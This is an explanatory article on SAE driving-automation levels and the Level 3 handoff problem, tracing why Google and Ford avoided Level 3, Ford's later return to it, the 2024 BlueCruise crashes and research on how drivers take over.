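# Handing control back to a human: why some carmakers skipped Level 3, and what that means for levels of AGI

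## What does a Level 3 car ask of its driver?

A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and relies on a person in the driver's seat to take over when it signals that it cannot continue. This transfer of control is called the handoff. Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, and Ford both announced that they would skip Level 3 because people who are not driving stop paying attention, though Ford has since changed course. Researchers have proposed similar scales for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people can do, and some of the middle levels also rely on a person to step in. If that backup is unreliable in a car, where the task is narrow and the driver is licensed, people should check it before relying on it elsewhere.

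The name "Level 3" comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles. SAE first issued its driving automation standard, J3016, in January 2014. It took most of the scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level at the top. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, J3016 began as a shared technical vocabulary and only later included the human roles. SAE wrote the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most of the edition's 41 pages are definitions.

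### The six levels

SAE defines the dynamic driving task, or the driving task, as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. The levels depend on who does which part of the task and who responds when the system can no longer do its part. SAE calls this response the fallback.

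| Level and SAE's name | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Person and system | Person | Person |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System |
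| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System |

At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and the person handles the other. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap behind the car ahead. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in scope. A Level 5 system can drive on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled person could manage, while a Level 4 system works within limits set by its manufacturer.

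Level 3 is the only level at which one party watches the road and another is the fallback. The system watches, and the person, who has not been watching, must act when the system reaches its limit. At Levels 0 to 2 a person does both jobs, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system does both. *Levels of Automation*, written for the public by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and ends its Level 4 entry with "you ride". In its Level 3 entry, the system drives and "you must be available to take over upon request".

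The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) keeps this division of roles and has new one-line descriptions of the levels. In the Level 3 description, the system drives within set limits, and a person has to take over after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle. SAE cautions that these descriptions are aids to understanding and do not replace the definitions.

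The definition of Level 3 also depends on a system's operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the manufacturer designed it (SAE calls these the operational design domain). One of SAE's examples is a system that works only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. A Level 3 system has to check that it is within its operating conditions and must not switch on outside them. A brief interruption in those conditions need not end the automated drive. SAE describes a system that needs visible lane lines but uses its digital map and the car ahead to get through a short stretch of faded ones. It gives up control only when the lines stay hidden for longer.

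A Level 3 system issues a takeover request when it is about to leave its operating conditions or when a fault stops it from driving reliably. This alert, which SAE calls a request to intervene, means that the person should promptly take over. The fallback-ready user is the person who must respond, and is qualified and able to drive. They can then either drive on or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state, for instance on the hard shoulder with the hazard lamps flashing.

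### One traffic jam at three levels

For example, a commuter's car might have a traffic-jam feature that steers and controls speed in dense motorway traffic. She drives to the motorway herself, joins the queue and switches the feature on. After twenty minutes of slow traffic, the car reaches a crash scene that the system cannot handle, where emergency workers are waving vehicles towards an exit. SAE uses similar crash scenes in its own examples.

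At Level 2 the commuter is the driver throughout. The feature steers and keeps the gap to the car ahead, while she watches both the road and the feature. A Level 2 system can recognise only some objects and events, and the definition of Level 2 does not require it to alert her, so it may carry on towards the emergency workers without any warning. She has to see them, realise that the car is not responding, and brake or steer at once.

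At Level 3, SAE's definition allows the driver to have spent the previous twenty minutes reading. When the system detects that it can't handle the scene, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds. She looks up, works out where the other cars and the emergency workers are, takes the wheel and follows the diversion. The car itself is in working order, so she doesn't need to stop it in a minimal risk condition.

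At Level 4 the driver is a passenger. The system may invite her to drive, but she doesn't have to accept. If she is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. She still has to drive the last few miles home if the feature works only on the motorway. A Level 4 taxi that covers whole trips needs nobody in the car. It can't depend on a remote person for the fallback either, because SAE classes a system that does so even occasionally as Level 3.

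If the commuter reaches for the wheel without being alerted, a Level 3 system has to give up control immediately, because she may have felt a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. But a Level 4 system may make her wait until the car is out of a tight bend.

### Supervising a system and answering an alarm

Level 2 needs a person who notices problems unprompted, while Level 3 needs a person who responds to an alarm. SAE calls the first activity supervision, which includes monitoring, and the second receptivity. It explains receptivity with the example of a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they weren't monitoring it.

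The mental demands differ as well. Supervision takes vigilance, or sustained attention to a task in which little happens. Level 3 removes most of that burden, but when the takeover request comes, the person must quickly regain situation awareness, the knowledge of what is going on around them and what is likely to happen next. *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3 conditional…* (Gerber, Schroeter and Ho, 2023) identifies keeping the fallback-ready user aware of the driving situation as a challenge at this level.

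The comparison with a fire alarm shows that a person can notice a signal without watching for it. But someone who hears a fire alarm only has to leave the building, while the commuter has to make sense of a traffic scene and control a moving car within seconds. SAE defines receptivity as the ability to "reliably and appropriately" focus attention in response to a stimulus. Only experiments can show whether people have that ability after twenty minutes with a book.

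SAE International expects the fallback-ready user to respond to evident failures of the vehicle even if the system gives no alarm. If a front tyre bursts, the car pulls hard to one side, and the user should feel this and steer to the shoulder. But SAE does not expect the user to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. Roughly, a failure is evident if a person looking elsewhere would still notice it.

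Drivers can find it hard to tell the two roles apart. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels, describes newer Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and may start lane changes themselves. A driver may easily mistake such a system for Level 3. The study also cites a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. A simple test from *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, is that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving, however much the car assists.

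### When the person does not respond

Suppose the commuter has fallen asleep at Level 3 and sleeps through the takeover request. SAE does not require the car to do anything, because J3016 is a set of definitions and "imposes no requirements". Up to this point, though, a system that its manufacturer wants to call Level 3 is expected to issue the request early enough for the user to respond, keep driving for at least several seconds, and disengage only after an appropriate interval. SAE does not specify how long that interval is, so it sets no standard for takeover time, the time from the request until the person has control.

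What happens next depends on the manufacturer. Some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition on their own in favourable circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside the lane. The car may also have what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lamps if the user still does not respond. SAE treats this as a vehicle function separate from the automated driving system and leaves it out of the classification. A car with neither feature could still qualify as Level 3. Regulators set the binding rules, for instance through UN Regulation 157.

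A Level 3 car that stops in its lane may look just like a Level 4 car to someone in the car behind, since a Level 4 car's minimal risk condition can also be a stop in the lane. The difference is that a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs one, so its passengers can count on it to do so. A Level 3 system that can do this in most foreseeable cases, but not all, is still Level 3, and SAE rejects descriptions such as "partial" Level 4. Even specialists seem to have found this boundary difficult. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), SAE International's announcement of the 2021 edition, lists clearer language on the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 among the chief revisions.

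SAE also holds that the sleeping commuter is still the fallback-ready user, because a level expresses what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what it expects of the person. In SAE's view, no set of tests could conclusively verify a car's level. Classifying cars by design and expectation is reasonable, since otherwise a car would change level each time its driver fell asleep. But it means that a Level 3 label is no evidence that the person behind the wheel will respond. A car can monitor its user, for example with a camera. SAE considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, but does not make it part of the definition of either.

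### A classification, with no order of climbing

SAE calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers 0 to 5 name different divisions of labour and do not rank systems by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so carmakers need not start at the bottom and work upwards. SAE gives the example of driverless airport shuttles, which have operated at Level 4 for decades on enclosed courses free of obstacles. By comparison, it describes a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather as much harder to build.

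SAE is not perfectly consistent on this point. The closing notes to its 2021 edition list, among SAE's changes to the German scale, distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels". Kim and colleagues observe that people still use the levels as a ranking in practice, despite SAE's explicit statement to the contrary. They also cite Stayton and Stilgoe's 2020 objection that the scale implies that automation increases in a straight line and that more of it is better.

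A level describes a feature, not a whole car. The same car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. Its level at any moment is that of the feature in use, so "Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with a Level 3 feature switched on. A carmaker that skips Level 3 therefore breaks no rule and omits no necessary stage. It has chosen not to sell a feature whose fallback is a person who has not been watching the road, and it can still sell features at Level 2, Level 4 or both.

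## Why did Google drop the car that hands back control?

Google dropped the car that hands back control after lending prototypes to its employees and filming them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the story in a speech at the Frankfurt motor show (Waymo, 2019). Google's self-driving car project began in 2009, and in under two years its cars completed ten difficult 100-mile routes around San Francisco without human intervention. The team then looked for something to sell. Its first idea was a car that would drive itself on motorways while the driver kept watch, with hands off the wheel if they liked. The team called it "AutoPilot", a name Tesla later gave its own system.

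### What the cameras recorded

Google described the test in its October 2015 monthly report, now online as Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The testers were employees from outside the project, and Krafcik added that they had long motorway commutes. Each drove a Lexus to the motorway, merged by hand, settled into a single lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage, so they had to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this. They knew that cameras in the car were filming them, and that Google would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules. In his March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, then head of the project, said they received two hours of training.

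The testers loved the car. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. A Porsche driver called the idea completely stupid on his first day, but later told the team that everyone should have one because people are terrible drivers.

But the videos showed people texting, putting on make-up and curling their eyelashes. At 65 mph, one man turned round to get a laptop out of his backpack, then turned round again for the cable to charge his phone. Another driver fell asleep at 90 km/h (about 56 mph). Krafcik said in Frankfurt that this last video made Google shut the project down after a few weeks of testing. Two years earlier, he had told reporters that the company decided a couple of days after the nap to work only on cars that need no human intervention (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, Reuters).

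Two former Google engineers told the New York Times reporter John Markoff that employees had climbed into the back seat, climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving (*Robot Cars Can’t Count on Us in an Emergency*, 2017). Neither Google's 2015 report nor Krafcik's speech includes these incidents.

### How the story came out

The main public accounts of the decision began in March 2015. That month, Astro Teller, who ran Google X, the lab that then housed the project, told a festival audience that humans were not a "reliable backup" for the system (Engadget, *Google ditched the steering wheel because people are unreliable*, 2015). Urmson gave his TED talk the same month, and Google published a written explanation in October.

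None of these three accounts mentions a sleeping driver. Urmson's favourite example was the man with the laptop, and he concluded from the test that "the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get". The nap became public in October 2017, when Waymo showed the videos to reporters, and Krafcik presented it as the turning point. The video is good evidence that someone fell asleep, but the claim that the nap decided the matter rests on Krafcik's word, and he joined the company only in 2015.

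The accounts also disagree about the date. Waymo's 2015 report puts the start of the test in autumn 2012. Teller gave the same season in a Wall Street Journal interview, excerpted in the blogger Darren D'Addario's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015). Larry Burns, a consultant to the project, wrote in a book that Google tested the system in 2012 and decided by the end of that year not to pursue it, according to Niedermeyer's *Dr AutoPilot and Mr Autopilot* (2019). Urmson and Reuters dated the test to 2013. Krafcik said 2012 in September 2017, in Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be…*, but "early 2013" in Frankfurt. A test that began late in 2012 and ended early in 2013 would fit most of these accounts, but not Burns's. Google has published nothing that settles the question.

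### Did the test concern Level 2 or Level 3?

Google's testers had to watch the road continuously, which under SAE's definitions is the job of a Level 2 driver. Writers nonetheless often present the test as a case against Level 3. Markoff, for instance, moves from the testers' behaviour to doubts about Level 3 cars. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* instead treats the test as a lesson about Level 2 systems such as Tesla's, which it considers either too buggy to be useful or good enough that drivers trust them too much. Google's engineers can't have had SAE's levels in mind when they planned the test, since SAE had not yet published them.

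The test and the planned product may also have been at different levels. SAE classifies a system by what its manufacturer designed it to do, and Urmson said the testers had to pay attention because the vehicle was experimental and "could still fail". A company can ask testers to supervise a prototype even if it plans to let customers read while the finished car drives.

The evidence on what Google meant to sell is mixed. The product Krafcik described in Frankfurt still required driver oversight, so it would have been Level 2. In its report on the speech, Business Insider compared the product with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. But in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dmitri Dolgov*, Dolgov, who has worked on the project since 2009 and is now Waymo's co-chief executive, described it as "maybe" a Level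 3 driver-assist programme. And Krafcik said, as Dave reported, that the videos had convinced the company it would be unsafe to rely on an alert to bring the driver back.

So the product would probably have used alerts, but a Level 2 car can sound alerts too. A Level 3 car also lets the driver stop watching between alerts, and Dolgov's tentative label is the only sign that Google meant to allow that. On balance, the planned car looks like a Level 2 system with alerts.

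The level matters because the two roles can fail in different ways. In a comment under the blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, dshr (2026) calls a handoff "positive" if the computer starts it and "negative" if the person does. Level 2 depends on negative handoffs, which a driver who is texting is in no position to make. At Level 3 the same driver may be doing nothing wrong. The test would count directly against Level 3 only if the cars had issued takeover requests that the testers missed or handled badly, and none of the public accounts describes such a case. A defender of Level 3 could even cite the test in its favour, since Level 3 drops the rule that Google's employees broke.

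Some of the evidence still applies to Level 3. A fallback-ready user has to be awake and able to reach the controls. The sleeping driver failed that requirement, and so did the people in the back seat, if Markoff's sources are right. The employees also broke a signed promise even though they were on camera and could lose the car, so it is hard to be confident that ordinary buyers would follow a looser rule with nobody from the company watching.

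Krafcik's argument applies to Level 3 more directly. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said in 2017. This loss of situation awareness could affect even a user who responds to the alarm at once. But a video of someone putting on make-up doesn't measure how well that person would take over. Google's 2015 report cited outside studies of takeover time but gave no measurements of its own.

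### What Google never published

Google has not published how many hours or miles the testers drove, how many of them stopped paying attention, for how long, or whether anyone came close to crashing. The number of testers is also uncertain, since Urmson said there were 100 and Krafcik spoke of "dozens". No account compares the testers with people driving ordinary cars, although Teller acknowledged that those drivers also do "really stupid stuff" such as texting. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the behaviour the automation caused.

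The test shows that serious inattention can appear within weeks, even among trained people who know they are being filmed. Laboratory research on vigilance gives reasons to expect this. Google's volunteers were not typical drivers. They may have been unusually ready to trust a Google car, but they had signed promises and could lose the car, which should have made them more careful than most.

The cameras recorded the testers, but there is no mention of the car warning anyone who looked away, so Google's testing doesn't show that drivers can't be kept attentive. Waymo's 2015 report says the team spent some time thinking about features to keep drivers engaged, and suspected that getting bored or tired people to pay attention is probably as hard as getting a car to drive itself.

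Other engineers were more hopeful. Raj Rajkumar, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked there with Urmson, had a prototype that beeped when the driver's eyes left the road. He told the podcast 99% Invisible that he expected cars to automate more and more situations over 10 to 20 years, until the last step to a driverless car was barely noticeable. Google abandoned its motorway car without publishing any test of this kind of driver monitoring, so its experience can't show that Rajkumar was wrong.

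### Other reasons for the decision

Krafcik told Business Insider that the attention problem was "one of the reasons" for the change of course. Waymo's 2015 report gives another in brackets, the chance to help people who cannot drive. Urmson's example was Steve, a blind man whose trip to work took two hours but would have taken half an hour by car.

Urmson also argued on technical grounds that gradually improving driver assistance would never produce a self-driving car, any more than practising jumping would teach a person to fly. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so a system that only corrects such mistakes rarely has to act. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile, which comes to 100 million decisions for each time a driver needs help. That figure overstates the gap between the two systems, because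 a car can often correct a poor decision a tenth of a second later. The argument also does little to rule out Level 3, since a Level 3 system has to make all those decisions too.

Google had commercial reasons both to keep the motorway car and to drop it. Krafcik described it as a quick way to get on the market, and Teller said that in autumn 2012 the team thought it had finished. According to D'Addario's excerpt, Teller called it an "existential" blow to discover that it hadn't. Google's safety explanation is easier to believe because the company gave up a nearly finished product. But Google also had a larger business in mind. Urmson told 99% Invisible that a privately owned car sits parked about 95% of the time and that sharing cars would use them better. A shared car that drives empty to its next passenger has no one in the driver's seat to take over, so neither Level 2 nor Level 3 would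 have been enough.

Liability for crashes would be another plausible motive, but Google's 2015 report, Urmson's talk and Krafcik's speech do not mention it.

### A car without a steering wheel

In 2013 Google began work on Firefly, a low-speed two-seater for city trips, designed without a steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. According to Scientific American's *Why Some of Google's Coolest Projects Flop Badly*, Teller said the team had to make it "hyper-clear to ourselves" that relying on a human backup would not work, and that the only way to do this was to build a car without those controls. Urmson thought a steering wheel carries an "implicit expectation" that the passenger will do something with it.

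Passengers could ask Firefly to pull over or press an emergency stop button. The early prototypes also had a removable wheel and pedals for test drivers, because California allowed self-driving cars on its roads only if a human could drive them. Google therefore still had a human backup while it tested a car designed to do without one. But the test drivers were there to supervise the car, and weren't commuters looking for something else to do during the drive.

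In 2015 Firefly carried a blind passenger on public roads in Austin, Texas. The car had no steering wheel or pedals, and no escort vehicles accompanied it. Dolgov recalled that the team made the trip only a few times, on a fixed route. Waymo later retired Firefly and put its system into Chrysler minivans, whose passengers had one button to start the ride and another to have the car pull over.

Dolgov still rejects the gradual route. In March 2026, the host of the podcast Cheeky Pint suggested to him that carmakers working up from Levels 2 and 3 would eventually converge with Waymo. Dolgov disagreed and called driver assistance and full autonomy "fundamentally two different problems". He accepted that work on one helps with the other and that a company could move from one to the other, but he expected the hardest parts of building a car with no driver to be very different from those of building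 driver assistance.

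## Why did Ford skip Level 3, and why is it now building it?

Ford skipped Level 3 because its managers doubted that a person who had stopped driving could regain awareness of the road in time. It returned to Level 3 after deciding that a driverless car would take too long to make money. Ford has not publicly explained how it would solve the attention problem.

In 2016 Ford announced a Level 4 car for 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals. It intended the car only for ride-hailing and ride-sharing fleets. *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021* (Lui, 2017) reports that Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, repeated the promise at the Detroit motor show the following January. Fields said passengers would not have to control the car "in a predefined area". In February 2017 Ford pledged $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, a months-old start-up whose founders had held senior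 posts in the Google and Uber self-driving projects.

### Buzzers, shaking seats and a second engineer

That same month, Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, told Bloomberg that the engineers who monitored Ford's test cars struggled to maintain situation awareness because the ride was so smooth. Ford's researchers had tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels. They had even put a second engineer in the car to watch the first. "It's human nature that you start trusting the vehicle more and more," Nair said. Bloomberg also reported that some engineers were dozing off.

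The engineers' lapses, like those of Google's commuters, are evidence about Level 2 supervision. But Ford had also tried alarms, and according to Nair, they hadn't solved the problem.

Ford also tested a system closer to Level 3, with sensors that read drivers' facial expressions and eye movements to judge whether they were alert and ready to take over. Drivers found the reminders incessant, and Nair compared them to being yelled at by the car. Fields concluded that owners would wonder why they had paid extra for the system if they still had to be alert.

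Ford had two objections to Level 3. If the car doesn't prompt its user to pay attention, the user may know nothing about the traffic when the takeover request comes, which is unsafe. If the car keeps prompting them, they get little for their money. The second objection is weaker, because SAE requires a fallback-ready user only to be receptive to an alarm. A camera could check that someone is awake and in the seat without triggering an alert each time they look at a book. Ford seems to have used its sensors to hold drivers to a stricter standard.

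Bloomberg wrote that these tests led to the car without a steering wheel. That may be right, but Ford had announced the car the year before, and the article does not date the tests. Nair could also have been justifying afterward a plan Ford had other reasons to like.

At the time, most carmakers disagreed with Ford. Audi and General Motors were among those that thought drivers could take over when needed, while Volvo agreed with Ford and Waymo. The research was inconclusive. Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a congressional hearing that some evidence suggested Level 3 might increase crashes, but that there wasn't enough evidence to justify banning it.

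### What Ford denied

Ford disputed the Bloomberg story within days. It told the website Autoblog that reports that its engineers "were falling asleep while testing autonomous vehicles" were "inaccurate". According to Brzozowski's *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars*, the company did not address the alarms.

Ford denied only Bloomberg's claim that engineers dozed off. Nair's quoted remarks mention trust and feeling no need to pay attention, but not sleep. Ford did not withdraw those remarks, and it restated the concern in the same statement, saying that high automation short of full autonomy could give the driver a "false sense of security" and make it hard to regain full awareness and control.

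Any citation of Ford's experience should therefore leave out the claim that its engineers fell asleep, or at least mention the denial. The rest of the account depends on Nair's word, because Ford published no figures on how often its engineers lost track of the road or how well they took over when they had to.

### The end of Argo AI

When Ford invested in Argo in 2017, it expected to have Level 4 on the market by 2021, but it did not launch the car that year. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen, the other main investor, stopped funding Argo, and the company closed. Jim Farley, by then Ford's chief executive, said "things have changed" since the 2017 investment, Smart Cities Dive reported. Ford wrote $2.7 billion off the value of its investment and reported a net loss of $827 million for the quarter, according to IoT World Today's *Ford, VW End Self-Driving Operations, Argo Closed*.

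Ford gave financial and technical reasons. On the earnings call, Farley said that the industry had put an estimated $100 billion or more into Level 4 and that nobody had a profitable business at scale (CUNY, 2022). John Lawler, the finance chief, saw profits "a long way out", and Argo had failed to attract new investors, according to Courthouse News. Doug Field, who ran technology and product development, told reporters that laser and radar sensors were still too expensive for cars sold in large numbers. He thought that building a robotaxi for dense city streets was harder than putting a man on the moon (Fortune, 2022). The Robot Report noted that Ford also wanted better algorithms that could run on the limited computing power of an electric car.

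Ford's reversal on Level 3 dates from this moment, more than three years before it announced a product. ABI Research's *Argo.ai Is a Canary in the Coal Mine for “Robotaxi or Bust”* quotes Farley calling it "mission critical" to develop "L2+ and L3 applications". ("L2+" is an industry name for the more capable Level 2 systems, not an SAE level.) He saw a huge opportunity to give customers back time in their vehicles. A Level 2 driver gets very little time back, because they have to watch the road. If Ford wanted to offer customers that time and could not wait for Level 4, it had to sell Level 3.

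Farley added that these applications would make transport safer, but the statement did not explain how a Level 3 car would deal with a driver who had lost track of the traffic.

### BlueCruise and the crashes of 2024

By then Ford already sold BlueCruise, a Level 2 system launched in 2021. It steers and controls speed on approved motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but it still relies on the driver. According to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with it by autumn 2026.

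BlueCruise uses a milder form of the driver monitoring that Nair had found so irritating. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away for five seconds straight, a visual warning appears, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. In the version Ford sold in 2022, however, a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer.

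In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined both crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs what the drivers were looking at.

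In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. At that speed, a car covers about 550 feet in five seconds. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. The screen would have been showing directions to a charging station. Between and after these glances, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (Another passage in the report gives a maximum total of 0.4 seconds on the road, but these glances add up to one second.) He had also received eyes-off-road alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each meant he had looked away for at least five seconds, so the NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds.

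The monitoring system nevertheless classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. The alerts seem to have brought his eyes back to the road only briefly, and he never recognised the Honda as a hazard. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. A woman driving ahead of him, whose car had no cruise control, saw the Honda in time to change lanes.

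The Philadelphia driver was facing the windscreen. She was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The camera's last picture shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, the system recorded his gaze as on the road every time.

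Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could cause sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to the drivers' overreliance on the automation, and found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively counter distraction. It advised Ford to warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already asks for a warning once a driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and the count resets only after the driver looks back at the road for two seconds.

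These were Level 2 failures in which the system did not ask the driver to take over, so the crashes do not show how a person would respond to such a request. Two crashes are also too few to establish a rate, and carmakers do not hear of every crash. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators. The NTSB also considered Ford's camera an improvement on systems that only sense hands on the wheel.

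The crashes matter for Level 3 mainly because Ford's monitoring system misjudged whether the driver was watching the road. Determining whether a Level 3 user can respond is harder, and a manufacturer that wants to do so needs reliable monitoring.

### Eyes off by 2028

Ford announced its Level 3 system on 7 January 2026, nearly three months before the NTSB presented its findings. Field said at the CES technology show in Las Vegas that "L3 eyes-off driving" would be ready for the road in 2028, on a new low-cost platform for electric vehicles. In the published version of the announcement, Ford (2026) argues that autonomy "shouldn't be a premium feature" and that designing driver assistance in-house costs 30% less than buying it from suppliers, but it does not mention the handoff.

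The system will work on certain motorways and cost extra, according to *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal. Field said Ford planned to use lidar, which measures distances with laser light. But George (2026), in *Ford's $30,000 EV Truck Platform Will Get Eyes-Off Driving In 2028*, wrote that Ford had not said whether it would include lidar, and quoted a spokesperson who mentioned only "a lot of flexibility in the future".

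By December 2026 Ford had named and priced the first vehicle on the platform, an electric pickup called the Fathom, due in 2027 from $28,350. Every Fathom will carry the hardware for a second generation of BlueCruise, which is meant to drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, including merges and interchanges. Perez pointed out in *Ford's $29,000 Fathom Will Have Hands-Free Driving* that this version is still Level 2. It was developed by Latitude AI, a subsidiary that Ford staffed with people from Argo. Levin reported in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that Ford plans to add more types of road and eventually whole journeys, but his account of the launch does not mention the 2028 eyes-off target. Ford has shown the supervised system it means to build on, but Level 3 is still a plan.

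### Has Ford answered its own objection?

Three features of the new system could partly address the problem Nair described. Lidar might detect a stopped car or a closed lane earlier and so give the user more warning, though it wouldn't affect what the user does during that time. Restricting the system to certain motorways removes pedestrians and most crossing traffic, which should make takeover requests rarer and the scene easier to read. Better driver monitoring could confirm that the user is awake. Ford has announced the first two, though there is some doubt about the lidar, and has not presented either as a solution to the problem. Ford did not discuss driver monitoring in its January announcement.

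The reasons Ford does give are commercial. In an interview, Sammy Omari, the head of Latitude AI, said of the new BlueCruise, "The price is really the point" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Competition is another obvious motive. General Motors had announced eyes-off driving for the same year three months before Ford did, and carmakers hope for subscription income from such systems. None of this makes a Level 3 Ford unsafe, but cheaper hardware and competition have no bearing on whether a driver can take over.

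Ford has also changed its view of trust. In 2017 the head of Audi's American business defended the intermediate levels as a way to build customers' trust gradually, while Nair saw growing trust as the reason his engineers stopped paying attention. Omari now argues much as Audi did. He told Lichtenberg that Ford's average truck buyer is 55 and that the company wants to lead such customers "up the autonomy ladders" one step at a time. By Nair's reasoning, drivers who have spent years with a supervised system that rarely fails would be the least prepared for a failure.

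Ford may have private evidence that Nair was too pessimistic. According to the NTSB, some BlueCruise cars send Ford a record of each alert and of whether the driver's eyes are on the road. Ford could use those records to work out how quickly drivers look up after a warning and how often they look away again. This would be only partial evidence, because it wouldn't measure how well drivers take over after reading a book for twenty minutes. Ford offered no figures of this kind from its records when it announced Level 3.

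## How well do people take over when they are asked to?

Most people who hear a clear, urgent alarm start to steer or brake within two or three seconds. But they handle the car more roughly than someone who was driving all along, and a minority respond far more slowly than average. The evidence comes mainly from driving simulators, where researchers can safely test how distracted people respond to an impending crash. It covers takeovers that follow a request, as at Level 3, not failures that drivers must notice themselves.

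### The steps of a takeover

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) divides a takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The commuter whose Level 3 car reaches a crash scene has to notice the alarm, look up from her book, and put her hands on the wheel and her foot on the pedals. She also has to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. These steps overlap, so she can be holding the wheel before she knows what is wrong.

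Researchers often measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This doesn't measure whether the driver chose the right manoeuvre, which is part of takeover quality. Takeover quality also includes how hard the driver brakes or swerves, whether they check for other cars, and whether they hit anything.

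People can get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, because reaching for the wheel requires no knowledge of the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which the time people needed to get their hands and feet into position hardly changed from one traffic situation to another. The movement may be close to a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer because people can see only part of the scene at a time and have to check the mirrors to see what is behind them. Someone who has been driving already knows most of this, but the commuter taking over has to find it out while the car keeps moving.

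### Quick reactions and rough driving

An experiment in a BMW simulator shows the difference between taking over quickly and taking over well. In *“Take over!”*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave 32 BMW employees a visual task on a screen, which half of them held in their hands. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they did not need to watch it. After about 14 minutes on a simulated motorway, at up to 120 km/h, a takeover alarm sounded just as the car in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane. Half had five seconds before they would hit it, and half had seven. For comparison, another 13 employees drove the same route manually, without an alarm.

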